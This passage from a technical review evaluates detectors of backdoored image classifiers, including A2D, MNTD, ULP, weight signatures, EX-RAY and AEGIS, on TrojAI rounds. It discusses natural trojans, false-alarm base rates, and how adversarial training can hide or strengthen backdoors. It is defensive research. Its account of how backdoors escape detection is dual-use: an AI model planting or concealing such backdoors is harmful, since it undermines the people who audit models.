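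A2D's AUCs do not depend on this choice, but some are inconsistent with the accuracies. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, the accuracy was 100%, which implies an AUC of 1, but the AUC was 0.969. For the input-aware attack, A2D caught 90% of trojaned networks with no false alarms, which implies an AUC of at least 0.9, but the AUC was 0.862. The two measures must come from different runs or networks.

Differences in training could also affect the results. Fares and Nandakumar trained the networks for LC, SIG and ISS with BackdoorBench, a standard software collection, and WaNet and the input-aware attack change the training process as well as the data. If the clean networks had ordinary training, some of the difference in sensitivity could come from the training method instead of the backdoor. A direct check would include networks that had the same altered training but no working trigger.

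In a smaller test on chest X-rays labelled normal or tuberculosis, Fares and Nandakumar compared A2D with expected transferability, which Xiang and colleagues developed for two-class classifiers. On blended triggers, A2D was 80% accurate and expected transferability 75%. On WaNet and the input-aware attack, A2D scored 87.5% and 100%, while expected transferability scored 50% on both. Xiang and colleagues' searches cover additive patterns and patches, so this seems to be another case where the probe cannot reproduce the trigger.

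### Why MNTD and ULP did so much worse

In its original paper, MNTD had AUCs above 0.9 on CIFAR-10 for patches and whole-image patterns, but in Fares and Nandakumar's comparison it was only 69% accurate on both. Unfamiliar triggers cannot explain the difference, because MNTD's original training used both types.

Part of the difference could come from comparing AUC with accuracy, though a detector with a high AUC can always reach a high accuracy with the right threshold. On a balanced set of networks, the best threshold gives an accuracy of at least

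1 − √((1 − AUC) / 2).

The MNTD paper reports an AUC of 0.92 on CIFAR-10 patches, which means that the best threshold would be at least 80% accurate on an equal mix of clean and trojaned networks. For its AUC of 0.998 on patches in handwritten digits, the minimum is 97%. In Fares and Nandakumar's test on digits, MNTD was 56.6% accurate, so either the threshold was badly wrong or MNTD ranked the networks much less well than it had before.

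Fares and Nandakumar trained half as many example networks, 1,024 of each kind. The smaller number is unlikely to be the main reason, since MNTD's developers had good results with only 128 of each.

The suspect networks also differed. MNTD's developers tested CIFAR-10 networks that were about 61% accurate, while Fares and Nandakumar used a larger architecture whose trojaned networks were 81% to 93% accurate. Networks trained on little data resemble these more accurate ones less closely, which could shift the scores and make the threshold wrong. MNTD's AUC also fell to 0.81–0.90 when its developers tested it on unfamiliar architectures with pictures of cats and dogs.

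But architecture does not explain the result for handwritten digits. For patches and blended triggers on that dataset, Fares and Nandakumar followed MNTD's design of two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They give no AUC for MNTD, so it is unclear whether the classifier or only its threshold failed.

Independent evidence suggests that ULP's original results are hard to reproduce. Hussein and colleagues ran Kolouri and colleagues' published code on the same CIFAR-10 networks and got an average AUC of 0.64, compared with the original 1.00. The standard deviation across the ten sets of images they trained was 0.06, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gap. On Tiny ImageNet, they got 0.74 instead of 0.94.

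Fares and Nandakumar report an accuracy of 62.3% for ULP on patches, close to what Hussein and colleagues found. Because ULP hardly works on patches, its low scores on warps and sample-specific triggers are weak evidence about how well it generalises.

### Signs in the weights

Detectors that examine only the weights need no probe, so they can miss a trigger only if it leaves different traces in the network. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) examines the final layer, which has one row of weights for each class. The network computes each class's score by multiplying that class's row by a list of non-negative features from the previous layer.

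During training, each image adds a multiple of its features to the row for its labelled class and subtracts from the others. Poisoned images come from many classes but all have the target label. The target row therefore gains features from every class, and its average weight should be unusually high. Fields and colleagues measure this with

Q = (largest average − second largest average) / (largest average − smallest average).

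If the largest row average is 0.03, the second largest 0.01 and the smallest −0.01, then Q is 0.5. In a network with eight classes, a Q above 0.468 marks an outlier at 90% confidence. The method needs no images or example networks.

The test covered 174 trojaned and 502 clean TrojAI networks. For polygon triggers, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of trojaned networks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean ones. The results for filter triggers are inconsistent. At a false alarm rate of 9%, the text gives a miss rate of 2%, while a table gives 16.3%. The table also gives a miss rate of 9.3% at a false alarm rate of 24.3%. A stricter threshold cannot catch more trojaned networks than a looser one, so only the 16.3% figure is compatible with the rest of the table.

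Filters were clearly harder to detect than polygons, even though nobody had trained this method on polygons. A likely reason is that the argument behind the method assumes a triggered image keeps most of its original features, which is true of a small patch but not of a filter that changes the whole image. A detector's assumptions, like its training data, can therefore make it better at detecting one trigger type than another.

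Huster and colleagues tested their weight classifier on Fashion MNIST and changed only the trigger between training and testing. This test comes closest to isolating the effect of a new trigger on a trained detector. The table gives the results with sorted weights.

| Training trigger | Test trigger | AUC, fully connected network | AUC, convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.83 | 0.97 |
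| Checkerboard | Watermark | 1.00 | 0.99 |

When the classifier trained on both triggers together, 20 training networks were enough for an AUC above 0.95. Only one of the four transfers was clearly worse than that. At least in small networks, a classifier can therefore learn signs common to small-patch and whole-image triggers.

Sorting made this possible, but it discards the position of each weight. It helped with networks trained from random starting weights. On one set of traffic-sign classifiers, for example, it raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. When networks start from the same pretrained weights, positions are informative, and Huster and colleagues found that sorting usually made detection slightly worse. A defender may therefore have to know how a network was trained to decide whether to sort the weights.

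The weight classifier's failure in TrojAI's round 13 also showed that good transfer in one experiment did not guarantee it in another. The trigger-inversion method succeeded in that round, with an AUC of 0.93. It runs a new search on each network, so the suspect network does not have to resemble any example network, but the search must still be able to imitate the trigger.

### Detectors moved between TrojAI rounds

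TrojAI's test team ran the competing detectors from rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the networks from each of the other rounds and compared the detectors' cross-entropy to see how specialised they had become.

Detectors generally transferred poorly between rounds. One team's round 2 detectors did well on their own round, generalised slightly to round 3 and did poorly on round 4. Another team's detectors did well on round 3 but poorly on rounds 2 and 4. A third team's detectors did well on round 4 but poorly on the two earlier rounds. Some of the first team's round 4 detectors transferred better, doing well on round 2 and reasonably well on round 3. The test team took this as a sign that detectors became more general as the programme progressed.

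These comparisons do not isolate the trigger type, because the rounds also differed in other ways, such as adversarial training. A detector could also have a poor cross-entropy even if it ranked the networks well, because its probabilities were wrong.

The test team also looked for overfitting within round 4. In several early submissions, one detector did very well on the training networks but poorly on the withheld ones. In the next submission, it did worse on the training networks but improved enough on the withheld ones to meet the programme's goal. Performance on known networks was therefore a poor guide to performance on new ones, even when the trigger types were the same.

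Comparing detectors across different kinds of task was even harder. Most detectors worked only on the task and type of data they were built for, so the test team could not simply run an image-classification detector on a language model.

### Sparse L1 detectors and unfamiliar triggers

None of these studies trains a classifier on sparse L1 perturbations from networks with one trigger type and tests it on networks with another. TOP comes closest, but its cross-trigger experiment on Fashion MNIST tested only the threshold, and its tests between TrojAI rounds changed other things besides the trigger type.

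Results for dense perturbations don't show whether detectors based on sparse perturbations work on new trigger types. Cassandra used L2 and L∞ perturbations both when it scored low on stealthier attacks and when it transferred successfully between two patterns on handwritten digits. A2D uses L∞ perturbations made on another network, and Edraki and colleagues' detector, which lost about two points on new filter triggers, also uses dense perturbations. Neither detector needs a trained classifier, so their results don't show whether one would transfer.

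TrojAI's round 2 would allow a direct test, because it contains both polygon and filter triggers in otherwise similar networks. Researchers could train one detector on sparse perturbations of the polygon networks and another on those of the filter networks, then test both on filter networks. If only the first failed, the problem would be its training set, whereas if both failed, the problem would be the use of sparse perturbations.

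## Clean models that look trojaned and trojaned models that look clean

A detector can misjudge a network even when it searches for the right kind of trigger, because a backdoor is only one of the things that affect sensitivity. Some clean networks are as easy to fool as trojaned ones, and some trojaned networks are hard to fool.

### What else affects sensitivity

Similar classes make a network easier to fool. TrojAI's traffic signs are single-colour polygons with a symbol in the middle. If two signs have the same shape and colour, a small patch that imitates one sign's symbol can make even a clean network mistake the other sign for it. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) shows such a patch, which a trigger search found in a clean network from round 3.

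Adding classes can make a clean model more or less likely to look trojaned, depending on the detector. A network with K classes has K(K − 1) pairs of source and target class, which is 20 for five classes and 600 for 25. A detector that searches every pair has thirty times as many chances to find two similar classes in the larger network. But moving images of all classes to one target usually gets harder as classes are added, and Neural Cleanse's masks for clean classes tended to be larger in networks with more classes.

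Architecture also has some effect. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks for small patches that would make a network assign images to a single class. The best patch succeeded on 76% of images in one architecture and 96% in another.

Ordinary regularisation seems to matter less. Tao and colleagues retrained one network several times, changing one setting each time, and tested each version with patterns they had made on other networks. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, made little difference, while smaller training batches lowered the patterns' success rate by about 20%. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) penalised the output for changing quickly with the input, but PGD still fooled their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks on every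 image. Adversarial training raised accuracy under the same attack from 0% to 93% on MNIST and 49% on CIFAR-10.

A network can also look sensitive because the defender has too few images. TrojAI supplied 10 to 20 clean images per class in rounds 2 and 3 but only 2 to 5 in round 4, where Liu and colleagues' trigger search had its highest false alarm rate. A pattern that works on 60% of images has a 22% chance of working on all of three randomly chosen images, but only about a 0.05% chance of working on all of fifteen. With three images, a search can therefore easily return a mediocre pattern that looks like a universal trigger.

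### Natural trojans

A natural trojan is a weakness that works like a trigger but comes from ordinary training. Tao and colleagues looked for natural trojans in 56 clean networks from public repositories, 40 of which were image classifiers. In one ImageNet network, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels sent 94% of the 50,000 validation images to the same class. The patch covered 0.9% of the picture, whereas a planted trigger in another ImageNet network covered 4.6%. A detector that used only patch size would rate the clean network as more suspicious than the trojaned one.

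Tao and colleagues counted 315 natural trojans, while Neural Cleanse found 24 and ABS found 53. The total depends on a broad definition that includes mixing in half of a picture from another class, which would probably change most classifiers' answers. Natural warps were rare. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the best warps succeeded on 32% of images on average, compared with 88% for patches and 68% for filters. A reliable warp is therefore better evidence of tampering than a reliable patch.

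The training data appear to be the main reason clean models can look trojaned. Tao and colleagues made patterns that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks and tried them on five others with different architectures. Most of the patterns worked on more than 70% of images, probably because all eight networks had learned the same superficial features. A defender with a second clean network trained on similar data could test a suspicious pattern on it. A pattern that works on both networks is more likely to be natural rather than planted.

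### TrojAI's study of its own false alarms

TrojAI's test team investigated whether natural trojans had caused false alarms in the programme. They took the best detector from each team, leaving out teams with poor cross-entropy, and counted how many detectors judged each network correctly at a probability threshold of 0.5. They considered a clean network a candidate for having a natural trojan if at least half of the detectors misjudged it. The first four rounds produced 7 candidates among 50 clean test networks, 2 among 72, 11 among 144 and 6 among 144.

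To find what the candidates had in common, the team compared their training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of networks. In round 4, only the adversarial training budget stood out, and most candidates had the largest budget in use. This evidence is weak because there were only six candidates and about one setting in twenty would stand out by chance. However, candidates in round 5, which tested text classifiers, also tended to have larger budgets.

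The team then attacked clean and trojaned traffic-sign networks from round 11. They placed patches either in a corner of the picture or on the sign, and optimised them to make each network misclassify images in a consistent way. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, as TrojAI's polygon triggers do. The team ran each attack five times from different random starting points.

Success rates were similar for clean and trojaned networks, and on average slightly lower for trojaned ones, which is the opposite of what the sensitivity hypothesis predicts. Trojaned networks were more sensitive only at the top of the range, where small and medium patches on the sign worked exceptionally well in some of them. Among the small patches that succeeded on more than 80% of images, 73% led to the trigger's target class when the attack started from a class that the planted trigger affected,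 compared with 18% when it started from another class. Without the patches that had recovered a trigger, the two groups looked alike.

For a detector, the strongest result from several searches can be more informative than the average. Searching from the right source class also helps, but a defender does not know which class that is.

The content of the patch also mattered. Plain black and random-noise patches had no effect in the corner at any size. On the sign, black patches sometimes worked, but optimised ones always did better.

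The test team concluded that natural weaknesses were milder than planted triggers and had not distorted the programme's results. The second conclusion needs more support. Only one of Round 11's 108 clean test networks was a candidate natural trojan, so there were hardly any shared false alarms for natural trojans to explain. The patch experiments also did not compare each network's weakness with the detectors' errors on that network.

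### How EX-RAY recognises a natural trigger

Liu and colleagues built EX-RAY to check triggers that another detector has found. A natural trigger should work by changing the features that distinguish the source class from the target class, such as the symbols on two signs. An implanted trigger should rely on other features. Given a trigger that moves images from class V to class T, EX-RAY works as follows:

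1. Record the activations of a hidden layer for clean images of both classes. The layer produces many feature maps, each of which responds to a different feature.
2. Find the smallest set of feature maps that, when swapped between V images and T images, also swaps the network's predictions. The result is a mask M₁ with a value between 0 and 1 for each map, where intermediate values mean a partial swap.
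3. Do the same for V images with and without the trigger, to get a second mask M₂.
4. Treat the trigger as natural if the masks overlap enough. As a further check, test whether each mask also works for the other pair of image sets.

The overlap test is

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > 0.8 × min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂),

where the sums run over the feature maps. Suppose M₁ is (1, 0.5, 0, 0). If M₂ is (0.9, 0.4, 0, 0.2), the overlap is 1.3, which exceeds 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so the trigger passes as natural. If M₂ is (0.1, 0, 1, 0.4), the overlap is only 0.1, and the trigger looks implanted. A network counts as clean if all the triggers found in it are natural.

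The swap has to work in both directions because a natural trigger may hide features of class V instead of adding features of class T. Copying features only from T to V could miss such a trigger.

Liu and colleagues applied EX-RAY to triggers that ABS had found in the training networks of rounds 2 to 4. They allowed large triggers in ABS so that it would miss few trojans, but this also increased its false alarms.

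| Round and trigger | Clean networks wrongly flagged by ABS | With EX-RAY | Trojaned networks caught by ABS | With EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, polygon | 218 of 552 | 19 | 254 of 276 | 198 |
| 2, filter | 293 of 552 | 32 | 260 of 276 | 204 |
| 3, polygon | 208 of 504 | 46 | 235 of 252 | 200 |
| 3, filter | 334 of 504 | 39 | 213 of 252 | 149 |
| 4, polygon | 355 of 504 | 53 | 137 of 143 | 105 |
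| 4, filter | 376 of 504 | 46 | 331 of 361 | 242 |

EX-RAY removed 78% to 91% of these false alarms, and in a separate test on 17 clean ImageNet networks, it removed all seven false alarms. But it also lost 15% to 30% of the correct detections on TrojAI networks.

A stricter limit on trigger size would also have reduced false alarms, but it would probably have missed more trojaned networks. In Cheng and colleagues' test on round 2, ABS raised only 34 false alarms but missed half of the 552 trojaned networks. With EX-RAY, the polygon and filter searches together caught 402 and raised at most 51 false alarms. EX-RAY also improved detection on the networks NIST had withheld, raising the AUC from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4.

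EX-RAY tests whether a network has been tampered with. A network that passes may still be unsafe, because an attacker who discovers a natural trojan in it can use that trojan.

### When trojaned networks are rare

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if few networks are trojaned. Suppose a defender screens 10,000 networks, of which 1% are trojaned, with a detector that catches 95% of trojaned networks and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. It flags 95 of the 100 trojaned networks and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about 16% of its 590 alarms are correct.

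Half of TrojAI's networks were trojaned, which makes its results look much better than they would if trojaned networks were rare. If only 1% were trojaned and the detection rates for round 2 polygon triggers stayed the same, about 2% of ABS's alarms would be correct without EX-RAY and about 17% with it.

A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it has the same error rates, and the defender acts only when both detectors raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, they jointly flag about 90 trojaned and 25 clean networks, so 78% of the joint alarms are correct. But if four-fifths of each detector's false alarms come from the same natural trojans, they jointly flag almost 400 clean networks, and only 19% of the joint alarms are correct.

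The false alarm rate would have to fall below 1% for half of the alarms to be correct, which is hard to verify with the usual test sets. A detector with a false alarm rate of 2% has about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 144 clean test networks in round 3.

### What adversarial training does to the signal

According to Liu and colleagues, small natural triggers made round 2 difficult for most teams, and IARPA added adversarial training in round 3 to suppress them by moving the classes further apart. A planted trigger should survive this because the network has also trained on images that contain it. Liu and colleagues ran ABS with the same limit on trigger size in both rounds, and it raised fewer false alarms in round 3, though still many when the limit was high.

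Removing natural trojans altogether can make a network less accurate on clean images. Tao and colleagues tested five adversarially trained ImageNet networks. When the perturbation budget in training was small, patches no larger than planted triggers still succeeded on more than 70% of images. At an L2 budget of 5, the patch had to be larger, but the network's accuracy on clean images was only 56%, compared with 76% after ordinary training.

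Adversarial training also makes trojaned networks less sensitive, which can hide the difference a detector relies on. In *Towards Backdoor Attacks and Defense in Robust Machine Learning Models*, Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay (2020) trained clean and trojaned networks, with and without adversarial training, then attacked them using PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5. Their accuracy figures give the following values for A2D's score, which is the share of its clean accuracy that a network loses under attack.

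| Network | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Fashion MNIST, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Trojaned, one square | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Trojaned, two squares | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Trojaned, faint fixed pattern | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Trojaned, faint adversarial pattern | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the score to about the same value for every network. The square triggers still worked on 83% and nearly 100% of images, but the faint patterns worked on only 21% and 23%, down from 99% and 53% after ordinary training. The score did not separate the networks trained ordinarily either, because the attack was strong enough to fool all of them almost every time.

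The faint patterns did raise the score on Fashion MNIST, but Soremekun and colleagues poisoned 30% of the training images to plant them and 1% to plant the squares. Each value comes from a single network and a dense attack. A sparse attack might find the squares, just as TOP still detected polygons in round 3.

Soremekun and colleagues also tested a version of Neural Cleanse on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a square trigger. They tried 14 combinations of budget and step size, and the target class never reached the outlier score of 2 needed to flag it. With the default settings, several clean classes scored higher than the target class. The same method found the trigger in a network trained without adversarial training. One network is not enough to show that small-trigger searches fail after adversarial training. K-Arm, which also searches for small triggers, still performed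 well in round 3, as did TRODO, while Odyssey's detector lost accuracy.

Their detector, AEGIS, works only on adversarially trained networks. For each class, it alters images heavily, by an L2 norm of up to 100 or 500, to turn them into examples of that class. It then clusters the network's internal features for the altered images together with those for real training images. A clean class should produce two clusters, one for each kind of image. In a trojaned network, the altered images for the target class should split further, because some acquire features of the class and others acquire features of the trigger. AEGIS detected 11 of 12 trojaned networks and flagged none of three clean ones. Adversarial training can therefore leave traces of a backdoor in the network's features even when it hides the backdoor from a test of how easily predictions change.

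### Whether the backdoor survives

Adversarial training can strengthen a backdoor. Weng and colleagues added small patches to 5% of the training images, all from the target class and correctly labeled. The trigger succeeded more often with adversarial training than with ordinary training: 67% versus 17% of images on MNIST, nearly 100% versus 64% on CIFAR-10, and 65% versus 4% on ImageNet.

Weng and colleagues argue that adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile features, and that a clear patch that always appears with the same label is a reliable alternative. The paper's NeurIPS 2020 meta-review favours the narrower claim that adversarially trained networks tend to pick up triggers that consistently match the class, rather than a general trade-off. In Soremekun and colleagues' experiments, where the poisoned images had wrong labels, triggers were on average somewhat less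 successful after adversarial training (68% against 76%).

*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) later found that the result also depends on the type and size of the perturbations used in training. On CIFAR-10, a clean-label patch trigger became more successful as the L∞ budget rose to 12/255, where it worked on every image. At 16/255 it almost stopped working, but accuracy on clean images had dropped to about 70%. Training on images with slightly shifted pixels cut the patch's success to 3% while keeping accuracy at 84%. For a blended trigger, an L∞ budget of just 4/255 reduced success from 98% to 5%.

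Testing a detector on adversarially trained networks requires checking that each backdoor still works. If training has removed the backdoor, labeling the network clean is correct, even though the test counts it as a miss. A network whose backdoor survives may be no more sensitive to sparse perturbations than a clean one, and finding the backdoor may require a better search. However, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected efficiently.
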